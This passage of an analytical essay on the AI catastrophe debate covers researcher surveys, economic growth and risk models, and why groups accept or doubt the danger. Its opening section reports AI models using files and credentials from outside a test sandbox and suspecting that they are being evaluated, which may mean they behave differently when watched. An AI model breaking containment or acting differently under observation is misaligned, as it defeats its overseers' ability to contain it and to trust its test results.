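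What happened next supports the case for gradual correction. Anthropic tested later models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain them, and counted how often they used files or credentials from outside it. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (November 2026) gives these rates:

| Model | Scenarios in which it used outside files or credentials |
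|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

Mythos 5 was one of the models in the earlier incidents. A fall from 39% to about 3% within months is a large improvement, as people who trust gradual correction would predict. OpenAI also took the problem seriously. Its *GPT-6 Astra* calls the model the company's best aligned so far and describes a new test based on an incident involving Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

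A rate of 3.1% is still about 31 cases per thousand such scenarios, though the rate in ordinary use should be lower because Anthropic had weakened the sandbox on purpose. But Mythos 5.2 was also more likely than other recent Claude models to voice suspicion that it was being tested, and Anthropic accepts that this makes its behaviour outside tests harder to predict. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that in 96% of cases an early version considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Part of the improvement could therefore come from the model behaving better when it suspects a test. To find out, researchers would need tests that a model can't tell from real work, and those become harder to build as models improve.

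### What AI researchers say

Older surveys of AI researchers predate the results of 2026, so they are not a reliable guide to opinion today. For years the largest was the AI Impacts survey, published in 2024, which questioned thousands of authors from leading AI conferences. According to Field's summary, roughly 40% of respondents saw more than a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes from AI, although the median respondent expected AI to take decades to exceed human performance. Many researchers therefore took the danger seriously even though they thought AGI was far off.

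Researchers also shared the sceptics' doubts about current methods. *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (Voss, 2026) reports that 76% of the 475 researchers surveyed by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence in March 2025 thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. This finding does not rule out reaching AGI by other methods.

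Field's own survey of 111 experts asked about the arguments themselves. The answers reflected the two views described earlier, of AI as a controllable tool or an uncontrollable agent. These are the shares who agreed with some of the statements:

| Statement | Agreed |
|---|---|
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% |
| Advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control | 51% |
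| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 27% |

Field's summary rounds the top figure to 78%. Since 77% of respondents agreed that researchers should be concerned and 43% agreed that the risks are overstated, at least a fifth must have agreed with both. The two views are compatible, just as a person can think newspapers exaggerate the danger of plane crashes and still want engineers to worry about them.

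### Does unfamiliarity explain low concern?

Field suggests that many AI researchers may be sceptical because they don't know the safety literature, rather than because they disagree with it. Only 21% knew the idea of instrumental convergence well or fairly well. (Field's summary says only 21% had "heard of" it, but the detailed results show that more had.) Among people who knew the term, 29% thought future AI would be a tool without its own goals, compared with 41% of the others. Among those familiar with scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise AI more capable than its supervisors, 15% thought people could always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest.

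Familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated only weakly (−0.23) with thinking that the risks are overstated, accounting for about 5% of the variation. Concern about AI could also lead to familiarity, rather than result from it, because people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about safety.

The small number of safety researchers could produce much of the gap even if learning the term persuaded no one. Suppose there are 100 experts, ten of whom are safety researchers who know the term and expect AI to have its own goals. Of the other 90, 20 know the term and 70 don't, but 40% of each group think AI will be a mere tool. Then 8 of the 30 people who know the term think so (27%), compared with 28 of the 70 who don't (40%). This invented gap is about the size of Field's, even though knowing the term changed nobody's view. In the real survey, about 9% of respondents worked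 on safety, and most of them came from a single AI safety fellowship.

Field also ran a small experiment in which each participant read one of four short passages, chosen at random. The passages included an argument by Stuart Russell that AI could escape human control and a news article that did not mention extinction. Concern rose slightly afterwards, but not by enough to rule out chance. If ignorance were the main cause of low concern, one might expect a good argument to have had more effect. But only 87 people read a passage and answered the questions after it, or about 22 for each text, and a few minutes' reading gives people much less knowledge than studying the subject would.

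People can also understand an idea without knowing its technical name. Half of Field's respondents expected advanced AI to develop drives for self-preservation, although most barely knew the term "instrumental convergence". And some sceptics, such as Thorstad, know the literature very well.

Unfamiliarity with AI safety ideas probably explains some low concern, but Field found that the most concerned participants were slightly less familiar with standard machine learning than the others. If sceptics should read about instrumental convergence before dismissing the danger, people who fear AI should also learn how developers train it before assuming that developers can't control it.

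## Economic doubts about speed, scale and whether the risk is worth taking

Many economists expect AI to become very capable but doubt that it will transform the economy quickly. If they are right, AI catastrophe may seem remote. Separately, some economists accept that the danger is real and ask whether faster growth and longer lives would be worth the risk.

### Acemoglu's calculation

Acemoglu (2025) makes the best-known case for small effects in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*. He estimates how much AI will raise total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. He multiplies the share of the economy's tasks that AI affects by the average cost saving on those tasks. For example, if a bakery spends 5% of its budget on bookkeeping and AI makes bookkeeping 20% cheaper, the bakery saves 1% overall.

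According to *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a critique, Acemoglu takes about 20% of tasks to be "exposed" to AI, meaning that AI could help with them. Using AI would be profitable for about 23% of those:

0.20 × 0.23 = 0.046

So AI affects about 4.6% of the economy. If it cuts the cost of those tasks by about 15% on average, the total gain is:

0.046 × 0.15 ≈ 0.007

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) puts Acemoglu's estimate at about 0.7% over ten years, or 0.07 percentage points a year.

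All three inputs now look too low. The 20% comes from judgements about what GPT-4 could do, and today's models can do much more. The 23% depends on the price and reliability of AI, so it should rise as AI gets cheaper and makes fewer mistakes. The cost saving reflects early evidence on AI as an assistant, and a system that finishes a task by itself could save more. Nobody has firm new values, but suppose the inputs were 50%, 50% and 30%. The gain would then be 7.5% over ten years, about ten times Acemoglu's. Computers gave the economy a boost of roughly that size in the late 1990s, which was welcome but did not transform civilisation.

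Before 2026, economists also disagreed about the inputs to their estimates. Karger and colleagues report that Aghion and Bunel started from the same research on exposed tasks but made different assumptions about adoption and profitability, and estimated gains of 0.5 to 1.3 percentage points a year.

A bigger problem is that the formula leaves out some of AI's economic effects. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* argues that the paper excludes the most important ones while claiming to cover AI's whole effect on the economy. An AI that invented a new drug, for example, would do more than make an existing task cheaper. Acemoglu's calculation is a reasonable way to estimate what AI assistants will add to output over a few years, but it can't show whether AI will eventually do most research or become dangerous.

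### Why adoption may take decades

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that even very capable AI will spread slowly. They distinguish several stages between a discovery and its effects on society. Researchers invent a method, such as the language model, and companies turn it into products, such as a code editor with AI built in. People and firms then decide whether to adopt the products, and use gradually spreads through society. This spread, called diffusion, can require firms to reorganise and governments to change laws.

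In a talk also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan uses the electrification of factories to explain why AI's effects may unfold over decades. Factory owners gained little when they simply replaced a steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came after they redesigned whole factories around electricity.

Safety concerns also slow adoption. Prospect describes two of Narayanan and Kapoor's examples. Hospitals have tried using AI to predict conditions such as sepsis, but it has often failed in real use. Self-driving cars took far longer to develop than people expected because so many unusual situations arise on the road.

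The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes both that advanced AI will spread slowly and that AI progress has strict speed limits. One reason to doubt the comparison with electricity is that a capable AI might help redesign a factory, which an electric motor couldn't do. Software also reaches new users faster than power lines did. But AI can't instantly win a regulator's trust or produce a power station, so some delays would remain.

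Narayanan and Kapoor later clarified in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that a "normal" technology can still have unpredictable effects on society, as cars and social media did. They note that AI companions and "AI psychosis" surprised most observers, while some widely predicted harms, such as AI manipulating elections, had not happened.

*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, responds to readers who accept the economic argument but not the reassurance about safety, among them the journalist Derek Thompson. (Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, also points out that Narayanan and Kapoor never called AI boring or unimportant.) The post clarifies that the economic and safety arguments are separate. Slow diffusion is a reason to expect gradual effects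 on jobs. The case against drastic measures to prevent misuse depends on resilience, which means spreading defences across society instead of relying on one barrier, such as keeping powerful models out of the wrong hands. The post warns that governments may be forced into more onerous and less effective measures if they don't invest heavily in resilience.

Separating the arguments makes the position clearer but also reveals a tension in it. If hospitals and government agencies take decades to adopt useful AI, they may also be slow to adopt defences against harmful AI, which criminals can use without reorganising a company or waiting for a regulator.

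### Models of explosive growth

Some economic models instead predict a fast transition. As an economy gets richer today, it can build more machines but not more workers. If AI could replace workers at nearly everything, the economy could in effect build more workers too. Extra output would pay for more computers and robots, which would produce more output. If AI also did the research, technology would improve faster with each round, and growth would keep accelerating.

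Karger and colleagues describe two reviews of these models. Trammell and Korinek found that growth could accelerate in this way if AI automated both production and research. Erdil and Besiroglu put the chance of explosive growth by 2100 at roughly 50% if someone builds AI that can broadly replace human labour, but acknowledge that regulation, physical limits or trouble aligning AI could prevent it. According to *‘The AI Dilemma’*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, Davidson tentatively gave a 30% chance in a 2021 report that growth will exceed 30% a year for at least ten years before 2100. Ten years of 30% growth would bring an economy to nearly 14 times its original size, compared with a 28% increase over ten years at 2.5%.

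Sceptics reply that the slowest essential task limits the whole process. Suppose building a house takes 100 hours of work and AI takes over 90 of them. The same builders can now build ten times as many houses, but no more than that until someone automates the other ten hours. Energy, land and slow medical trials could limit the wider economy in the same way.

Both models' conclusions follow from their assumptions, so the main question is whether something essential will stay scarce after AI has automated most work. AI's recent success in mathematics is weak evidence about this, because writing a proof doesn't require constructing anything or testing treatments on patients. Even if bottlenecks eventually limit growth, the economy could grow a lot first. If it grew tenfold over twenty years before stalling, growth would average about 12% a year over that period.

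### What economists and others forecast

Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues asked 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public what they expected. The AI experts worked at AI companies or on AI policy. Superforecasters are people with a record of accurate predictions in forecasting tournaments. Respondents took eight hours on average to complete the survey.

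Participants considered three scenarios for AI in 2030. In the slow one, AI is a capable assistant that can do half of the freelance programming jobs that would take an experienced person a day. In the moderate one, it can do almost all such jobs that would take five days. In the rapid one, it surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and robots can help in any home or factory. The average economist gave these scenarios probabilities of 39%, 47% and 14%.

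Participants then forecast average annual growth in US gross domestic product (GDP), the total value of what the country produces. The table shows the median forecasts for the five years before each date.

| Group | 2030, overall | 2030, if progress is rapid | 2050, overall | 2050, if progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
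| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

No group's median was close to 30%, even in the scenario where AI outperforms people at most things by 2030. But in that scenario economists did expect the share of adults working or looking for work to fall from about 62% to 55% by 2050, with AI eliminating around 10 million jobs. They also expected the richest tenth of households to own 80% of the country's wealth, a level last seen in 1939.

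The economists gave reasons similar to Narayanan and Kapoor's, citing decades-long delays with earlier technologies, shortages of energy and chips, an ageing population and trade wars. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a plain summary of the study, adds that several economists doubted a developed economy could sustain double-digit growth, because none ever has. Some also listed existential risk among the things that might hold GDP back.

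The economists were less confident than their median forecasts suggest. If AI progress is rapid, the median economist saw a 10% chance that growth in 2050 would be below 1% and a 10% chance that it would be above 7%.

The survey may also understate how much growth experts now expect. Only 121 of the 4,866 experts invited were in the final sample. The survey pages displayed historical data prominently, which may have pulled forecasts toward past growth rates. The survey also closed before AI's major mathematical results of 2026. But a separate panel, questioned in February, considered rapid progress more likely and still gave very similar economic forecasts. Better AI may therefore do little to change economists' growth forecasts unless it also gives them a reason to expect faster adoption.

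### Where the variation comes from

People might give different growth forecasts because they disagree about how capable AI will become, or because they disagree about what capable AI would do to the economy. Karger and colleagues tried to separate these explanations by breaking down the variance of the forecasts. Variance is a measure of how spread out a set of numbers is. For the economists' forecasts of growth to 2030, the method worked roughly like this:

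1. Each economist gave a low, middle and high forecast, both overall and on the assumption of rapid progress. The researchers turned these into curves showing how likely the economist thought each growth rate was.
2. From those curves and the economist's probability of rapid progress, they worked out what the economist must expect if progress is slow or moderate.
3. They pooled everyone's curves and measured the total variance.
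4. They split the variance into a part due to the difference in average growth between the two scenarios (rapid, or slow to moderate) and a part that remained within each scenario.
5. They split each part again, into economists' own uncertainty and disagreement among economists.

| Source of variance | Economists' own uncertainty | Disagreement among economists | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which scenario happens | 4.9% | 0.3% | 5.1% |
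| What growth will be within a scenario | 78.7% | 16.1% | 94.9% |

Only about 5% of the variance comes from the pace of AI progress, and nearly all of that reflects individual economists' own uncertainty. Disagreement among economists about AI progress accounts for just 0.3% of the total variance, while their disagreement about growth within a scenario accounts for 16.1%. (The rows don't add up exactly because of rounding.)

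These numbers are low largely because economists think rapid progress is unlikely and would add only about one percentage point to growth, so their growth forecasts depend little on which scenario happens. The same method can produce a high number, as in an example Karger and colleagues invented. Two forecasters expect growth of 6% or 8% with rapid progress and about 2% without it. One gives rapid progress a 40% chance and the other 10%, and the difference between the scenarios accounts for 89% of the variance.

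The scenarios are also rough. Two economists might imagine different machines when they read "rapid", and the method would count some of that difference as a disagreement about economics. It would do the same with a disagreement about whether progress will be slow or moderate, because the analysis combines those two scenarios. Combining them probably doesn't overturn the result, since their median growth forecasts were only 0.6 percentage points apart.

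The 5% figure doesn't apply to extinction, because the analysis covered growth, employment, income and wealth, and the shares would be different for another outcome. Two forecasters could agree that AI has a 10% chance of causing extinction if progress is rapid and no chance otherwise. If one puts the chance of rapid progress at 50% and the other at 10%, their estimates of extinction are 5% and 1%, and the whole difference comes from their views on capabilities. Real people may disagree about both the chance of rapid progress and the risk of extinction if it happens, but a survey about GDP can't show how much each contributes to their disagreement about extinction.

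### Catastrophe without a boom

Even if economists are right about growth, a catastrophe could come first, because a weapon can do enormous harm without adding much to GDP. If someone used AI to design a deadly virus, growth might stay at an ordinary 2% until the virus spread. *AI is Not Normal Technology* similarly argues against Narayanan and Kapoor, accepting that AI's effects may arrive gradually but denying that this makes AI a normal technology. It names biological attack as a concrete danger.

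AI could also escape control before most businesses had adopted it. When AI models broke into outside systems in 2026, they did so during tests, so the break-ins did not depend on businesses adopting the models. An AI company can also use its own models for research long before other firms have worked out how to use them, so slow adoption elsewhere would not necessarily slow AI development.

Economic doubts are more reassuring about gradual disempowerment than about the other dangers, because it requires AI to replace human work in much of the economy. If that takes fifty years, people will have time to notice and respond. Slow growth could also limit the money available for building larger AI systems, which would delay the other dangers.

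### How much risk would prosperity be worth?

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the Stanford economist Jones (2023) supposes that AI raises growth from 2% to 10% a year but might kill everyone, and asks how much of that risk would be worth taking. His answer depends mainly on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer.

In one version of the model, each year of using AI brings 10% growth and a 1% risk of extinction. Society should keep using AI as long as the extra growth is worth more than the lives it puts at risk. Jones estimates that Americans value a year of life at about $250,000, or roughly six times their average annual consumption of $40,000. This multiple rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose. In this version, society should stop when the multiple reaches ten, which is 10% growth divided by a 1% risk.

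Jones compares two main assumptions about the value of extra consumption. If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing (logarithmic utility), the value of life rises slowly. Consumption has to grow 55-fold, which takes 40 years, before a year of life is worth ten times annual consumption. By then, the accumulated chance of extinction is 33%.

If each doubling of consumption instead adds half as much wellbeing as the one before, the value of life rises much faster. Society should then stop once consumption has grown by only 57%, which takes about four and a half years and brings an accumulated risk of 4%. This assumption also puts a ceiling on wellbeing. On Jones's scale, an average American is at 6 today, and infinite wealth would raise that only to 7.

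The answer also depends heavily on the level of risk. If the risk is 2% a year instead of 1%, society should not start at all under either assumption. Jones calls both risk figures "completely made up".

In a second version, society takes the whole risk at once when it adopts AI. The table shows the largest one-time risk of extinction worth accepting for different benefits.

| What AI brings if all goes well | Each doubling adds about the same wellbeing | Each doubling adds half as much as the last |
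|---|---|---|
| 10% growth | 35% | 4.9% |
| Infinite consumption at once | 93% | 7.1% |
| 10% growth and half the death rate | 57% | 29% |

Longer lives make a large difference because extra years don't lose their value as extra consumption does. A rich person gains little from a tenth television but a great deal from another healthy decade. In the model, halving the death rate raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, so a person who cares only about surviving may accept a considerable risk from AI to avoid dying of cancer or heart disease.

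This argument treats extinction as many individual deaths. Jones acknowledges that the model does not distinguish between a certainty that 10% of people will die and a 10% chance that everyone will. Many people think risking extinction is worse, because nobody would be left to rebuild or have children, so they would accept less risk than the table suggests.

*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) gives another reason for caution. Models of this kind use a single number to describe both how people value extra consumption and how much existential risk humanity should accept. Economists can estimate the first from how people save and spend, but this behavior doesn't show what chance of extinction people would accept for everyone.

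Giving more weight to future generations does not settle how much risk is acceptable either. In Jones's model with infinite consumption and rapidly diminishing benefits, it lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1%, because more future lives are at stake. But if AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises to 91%, because future people would live longer too. A result that depends this heavily on the assumed death rate is a poor guide to policy.

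Jones acknowledges that the models also leave out the option of waiting to make AI safer first. More people would die during the wait if AI would have cured diseases in that time, but a delay of a few years could be worth it if it greatly reduced the risk. The risk would also fall on people who did not choose to take it. Jones finds that poor people should be more willing than rich people to risk their lives for growth, but only if the growth reaches them.

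In a later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) uses the $10 million value that US officials typically place on preventing one death. At that rate, avoiding a 1% risk of dying is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per head. If the danger is spread over twenty years, that would justify spending about 5% of GDP annually, provided the money removed the risk.

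Nobody knows how large the risk is or how much spending would reduce it, so Jones ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions about both. On average, the best amount to spend was 8% of GDP, even though the calculation gave no value to future generations. In about a third of the simulations the best amount was zero, because the risk was too small or the money would have achieved too little. Economic reasoning can therefore support building advanced AI, but it doesn't support ignoring the danger unless one of those two conditions holds.

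## Why some communities accept the claim, and whether motives discredit a belief

People who accept the claim of AI catastrophe include rationalists, effective altruists, staff of AI companies, some senior AI scientists and part of the populist right. Critics often attribute their belief to something other than evidence, such as a need for religion or a wish to sell software. Believers explain scepticism in much the same way. Some of these explanations are partly right, but a bad reason for holding a belief doesn't make the belief false.

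### How each community came to the claim

Rationalists were the first to accept the claim, mostly through abstract argument. In 2001 Yudkowsky, who later founded LessWrong, used a toll bridge to distinguish two kinds of caution. A cautious forecaster of the bridge's revenue assumes half the expected traffic, while a cautious engineer assumes ten times the expected traffic, most of it heavy trucks. Yudkowsky wanted people designing AI to think like the engineer and plan for machines far more powerful than they expected. The example helps explain why both sides in this dispute consider themselves careful, though it is a reason to prepare for powerful AI, not to predict it.

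Effective altruists came to accept the claim by comparing causes. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of existential catastrophe over the next century at about 1 in 10 from misaligned AI and 1 in 1,000 from climate change. Someone who accepts those numbers and wants to do as much good as possible will probably choose to work on AI. But the numbers are Ord's own judgements, and there are no past AI catastrophes to check them against.

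Some senior scientists came to accept the claim because progress in their own field surprised them. Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in May 2023 to speak freely, had thought AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away, but no longer believed that. Yoshua Bengio also became much more worried after ChatGPT appeared.

Many employees of AI companies were worried about AI before they were hired. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021, partly out of concern about safety, and the company attracts people who share that concern. Other employees of AI companies became alarmed by what they saw at work.

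The populist right mostly comes to the claim through distrust of large technology companies. Its best-known converts are Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, and the broadcaster Glenn Beck. They don't speak for the whole American right. Gold (2026) reports in *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign* that the administration is casting effective altruists as the enemy.

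### Who answers surveys of AI safety workers

People who work on AI safety give much higher estimates of the danger than other AI researchers do.

| Who answered | Result |
|---|---|
| Authors at two leading machine learning conferences (2022) | 48% saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction |
| Researchers on long-term AI topics at AI companies and safety organisations (2021) | 91% saw at least a 10% chance that AI would make the future drastically worse by not doing what people intended |
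| Attendees at a summit on existential risk (February 2026) | The median chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25% |

The three questions were different, so the rows are only roughly comparable. For example, a future "drastically worse" than it could have been might still be pleasant.

The Centre for Effective Altruism chose whom to invite to the summit, a small meeting for leaders in the field. The 59 published estimates of the danger ranged from 5% to 95%. One critic complained that the organisers had invited people who largely agreed with one another and sent them memos by prominent members of the same circle. The critic guessed that those invited represented about 30% of thinking in the field. The organisers accepted that the guests were a selected group but thought many had answered before reading the memos.

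These surveys are a good guide to what committed people think, but they can't show what a typical expert would conclude after studying the question, because people who find the danger small have little reason to stay in the field.

### The superintelligence statement of October 2025

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a one-sentence call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it can be done safely and "strong public buy-in". The institute later counted almost 65,000 signatories, including eight Nobel laureates and researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Bannon and Beck signed, as did Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser.

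The signatories had quite different reasons. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, quotes several of them:

| Signatory | Reason given |
|---|---|
| Stuart Russell, computer scientist | The developers themselves see a significant chance of human extinction |
| Stephen Fry, actor | Nobody could understand or control such a power |
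| Mary Robinson, former president of Ireland | It threatens "the very foundations of our common humanity" |
| Johnnie Moore, evangelical leader | It is dangerous, immoral and unnecessary |
| Joseph Gordon-Levitt, actor | Companies want AI that will "groom our kids" and sell advertisements |

Gordon-Levitt's reason is closer to the ethics-first critics' concerns than to Russell's. Daron Acemoglu also signed, although he expects AI's economic effects to be small. These positions are consistent, because someone can doubt that superintelligence is near and still want it banned.

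So the statement is evidence of wide support for a policy, and much weaker evidence that its signatories accept all five premises. It came with a poll in which 64% of Americans thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and only 5% supported the current unregulated course. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, summarized this as "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". He seems to have counted everyone who didn't choose the current course as an opponent of the race.

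### The warnings of September 2026

Company staff had begun to organise before Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. In July, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement from 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately slowing automated AI development. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan signed it. The request was modest, since it did not call for an actual slowdown.

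Coxon's post of 8 September was much blunter. *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026) reproduces it in full. Coxon wrote that executives and senior researchers choose their words to "sound sensible" in the press but express fear in private. He thought many people at OpenAI had not absorbed what was at stake. He wrote that people at Anthropic had, but that they believed they must build the technology themselves because nobody else would act responsibly.

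Colleagues who kept their jobs then backed Coxon. In *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, Nolan (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Hubinger added that the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Hours before Coxon's post, OpenAI's vice-president of research, Aidan Clark, had asked "if things are moving too fast" and said he wasn't sure, according to Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026).

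The heads of both companies called for a slowdown within days. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a surge of public attention to AI risk.

These warnings are strong evidence that some well-placed people are sincerely afraid. They are weaker evidence of how common the fear is, since employees who weren't worried had no reason to post anything. Marks's remark about seniority is based on an insider's impression rather than a survey.

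### How acceptance spreads

Accepting the claim usually means following an argument through several steps to an event that nobody has seen. Some people are comfortable doing this, while others take a strange conclusion as a sign that one of the steps is wrong. Neither habit is always right. In early 2020, people who worked out how fast coronavirus infections were doubling saw the pandemic coming before many others did. But in the late 1960s, similar reasoning about population growth led some scientists to predict that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the following decade, which did not happen.

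Shared thought experiments make a long argument easier to pass on. In a rationalist group, the word "paperclips" can stand for the whole argument about instrumental convergence. But newcomers may also pick up the example's assumptions, including the doubtful one that an AI system would have a single fixed goal.

People also rely on friends they consider thoughtful. This is often sensible, but they can easily count the same evidence many times. Suppose a student gives the claim a 1% chance and thinks a careful person is twice as likely to accept it if it is true as if it is false. One such person's agreement should raise her estimate to about 2%. If nine people had reached the same view independently, it should rise to about 84%. But if all nine were persuaded by the same essay, their agreement is little more evidence than one person's, and her estimate should stay near 2%.

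Self-selection into jobs can also concentrate a belief in one field. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 young researchers fear a catastrophe. If a fifth of them and one in 200 of the other 9,000 go to work on AI safety, the field will have 200 believers and 45 doubters. About 82% of its members will fear catastrophe, compared with 10% of the original group, even though nobody has changed their mind.

Finally, some people keep quiet until others speak because they don't want to be the only one who looks alarmed. A group can therefore seem calm even if most of its members are privately worried. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed the July statement partly to establish "common knowledge" that the industry might need to coordinate. Speaking up only reveals what people already think, so this is the one process described here that could make acceptance spread faster without making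 anyone's judgement worse.

### Explanations meant to discredit believers

One popular explanation is that fear of AI is a secular religion. In *The AI Apocalypse*, an essay for the Social Science Research Council, Thelot (2026) finds the same six stages in religious prophecies and AI forecasts: a flawed world, a prophecy, a time of trials, a threat to humanity's survival, a rescue and a paradise. Thelot concludes that the warnings matter less for policy than as an expression of "repressed ancient anxieties".

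The resemblance is real, but it partly comes from combining AI optimists with pessimists. Thelot's version joins a prophecy that AI will free people from their mortal bodies, which some optimists hope for, to a threat to survival, which pessimists fear. Many pessimists promise no paradise and want to stop the whole process, whereas in the religious stories the upheaval has to happen. A real asteroid heading for Earth would also fit most of the stages, and astronomers would still be right to warn people about it.

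Thelot also cites a list of more than 200 failed predictions of the end of the world. That is a good reason to be suspicious of such predictions, although nobody would be around to record a successful prediction of extinction. A forecast is better judged by how people arrived at it. Climate scientists warn of disaster too, but their models have a good record of predicting how much the world would warm. Forecasts of AI catastrophe have no comparable record, and this weakness would be just as serious if the forecasts did not resemble a religion.

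There is less evidence for the status anxiety explanation, in which people who are proud of their intelligence fear losing their place to a machine. If that were the main cause, fear should be most common among highly educated people and people in technology. But in the surveys described earlier, education made little difference, and people who had worked in technology were hardly more concerned than everyone else. These surveys cover the general public, so status anxiety could still affect small groups of researchers.

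The charge that companies are selling a product deserves more attention, because a firm can promote its software by calling it dangerously powerful. Nolan reports that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion, and that OpenAI hoped for more than $1 trillion. Huxiu's *谁在给我们制造 AI 焦虑* (2026), a Chinese article on who is manufacturing anxiety about AI, gives the example of Project Glasswing, where Anthropic warned that AI had crossed a dangerous threshold and, on the same page, listed the price at which a dozen selected organisations could use its model.

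Warnings can also help companies influence the rules. In ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, argues that such warnings distract from existing harms, pointing to military AI that already helps to kill people. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, blames a "Doomer Industrial Complex", and Trump has called talk of risks to humanity a "HOAX" designed to help China.

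Some of the companies' behaviour doesn't look like marketing. Hubinger admitted that Anthropic has no plan for aligning superintelligence, which is an odd thing to tell investors. An Anthropic spokesperson also pointed out that the company has asked for regulation for years. NPR's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026) reports that OpenAI would delay its sale of shares. This may be less of a sacrifice than it looks, because Nolan had reported three days earlier that the sale was already slipping towards 2027. OpenAI had also begun training a much more powerful model less than two weeks before Coxon's post.

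AI companies probably believe their warnings of catastrophe and also benefit from them. But they can't have invented the fear to sell chatbots, because Yudkowsky and others were writing about it long before chatbots were good enough to sell.

### Explanations meant to discredit sceptics

Believers have their own explanations for why others disagree. One is that people whose salaries or investments depend on AI have a reason not to see its dangers. Another, subtler explanation is that academic researchers who remember the field's past funding cuts may dismiss any talk of superintelligence to protect its reputation. Researchers had made grand promises in the field's early decades and lost funding when they failed to keep them. In 1973, for example, a critical report led Britain to cut its support for AI research sharply.

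Income is clearly not decisive, because more than a thousand people who earn their living from advanced AI signed the July statement. It may still have some influence, since the signatories were self-selected and many of their colleagues may have been less willing to sign because of their own salaries.

A second explanation is that sceptics deny the danger because it is too frightening to contemplate. Yudkowsky has described feeling, when he was younger, that human extinction was "not allowed", and he thinks many people feel the same about things they trust, such as technology or democracy. Little direct evidence supports this as a general account of scepticism. *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), a survey of objections, observes that people who think superintelligence is impossible typically agree that it could be harmful if it existed, so they are at least willing to consider the frightening possibility.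 The explanation is also too easy to reverse, since a sceptic can say that believers enjoy being frightened.

The most serious accusation is that companies manufacture doubt. From the 1950s, tobacco companies worked to convince the public that the link between smoking and cancer was unsettled, so that governments would not regulate them. Oil companies later did the same with climate change. ExxonMobil questioned the science in its publicity while its own scientists confirmed it.

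As late as 2018, nobody was running large advertising campaigns against the idea of dangerous superintelligence. But in August 2025, according to Fortune (2025), OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz backed Leading the Future, a $100 million network of super PACs (American political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums). The network supports candidates friendly to the industry and opposes those who would restrict it. By April 2026 it had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026).

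Brockman's money makes OpenAI look a little like ExxonMobil, with researchers warning of danger while an executive pays to keep regulation light. But someone can oppose regulation without denying the danger. They might accept that AI could kill everyone and still think American rules would only help China build it first.

The clearest evidence that people have been paid to spread doubt comes from Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*, published in November. It found that more than 80 influencers on X had probably been paid to share articles favourable to the industry, some of which attacked "AI doomers". Most of the posts did not disclose a sponsor. One named Build American AI, a group connected to Brockman and the founders of Andreessen Horowitz.

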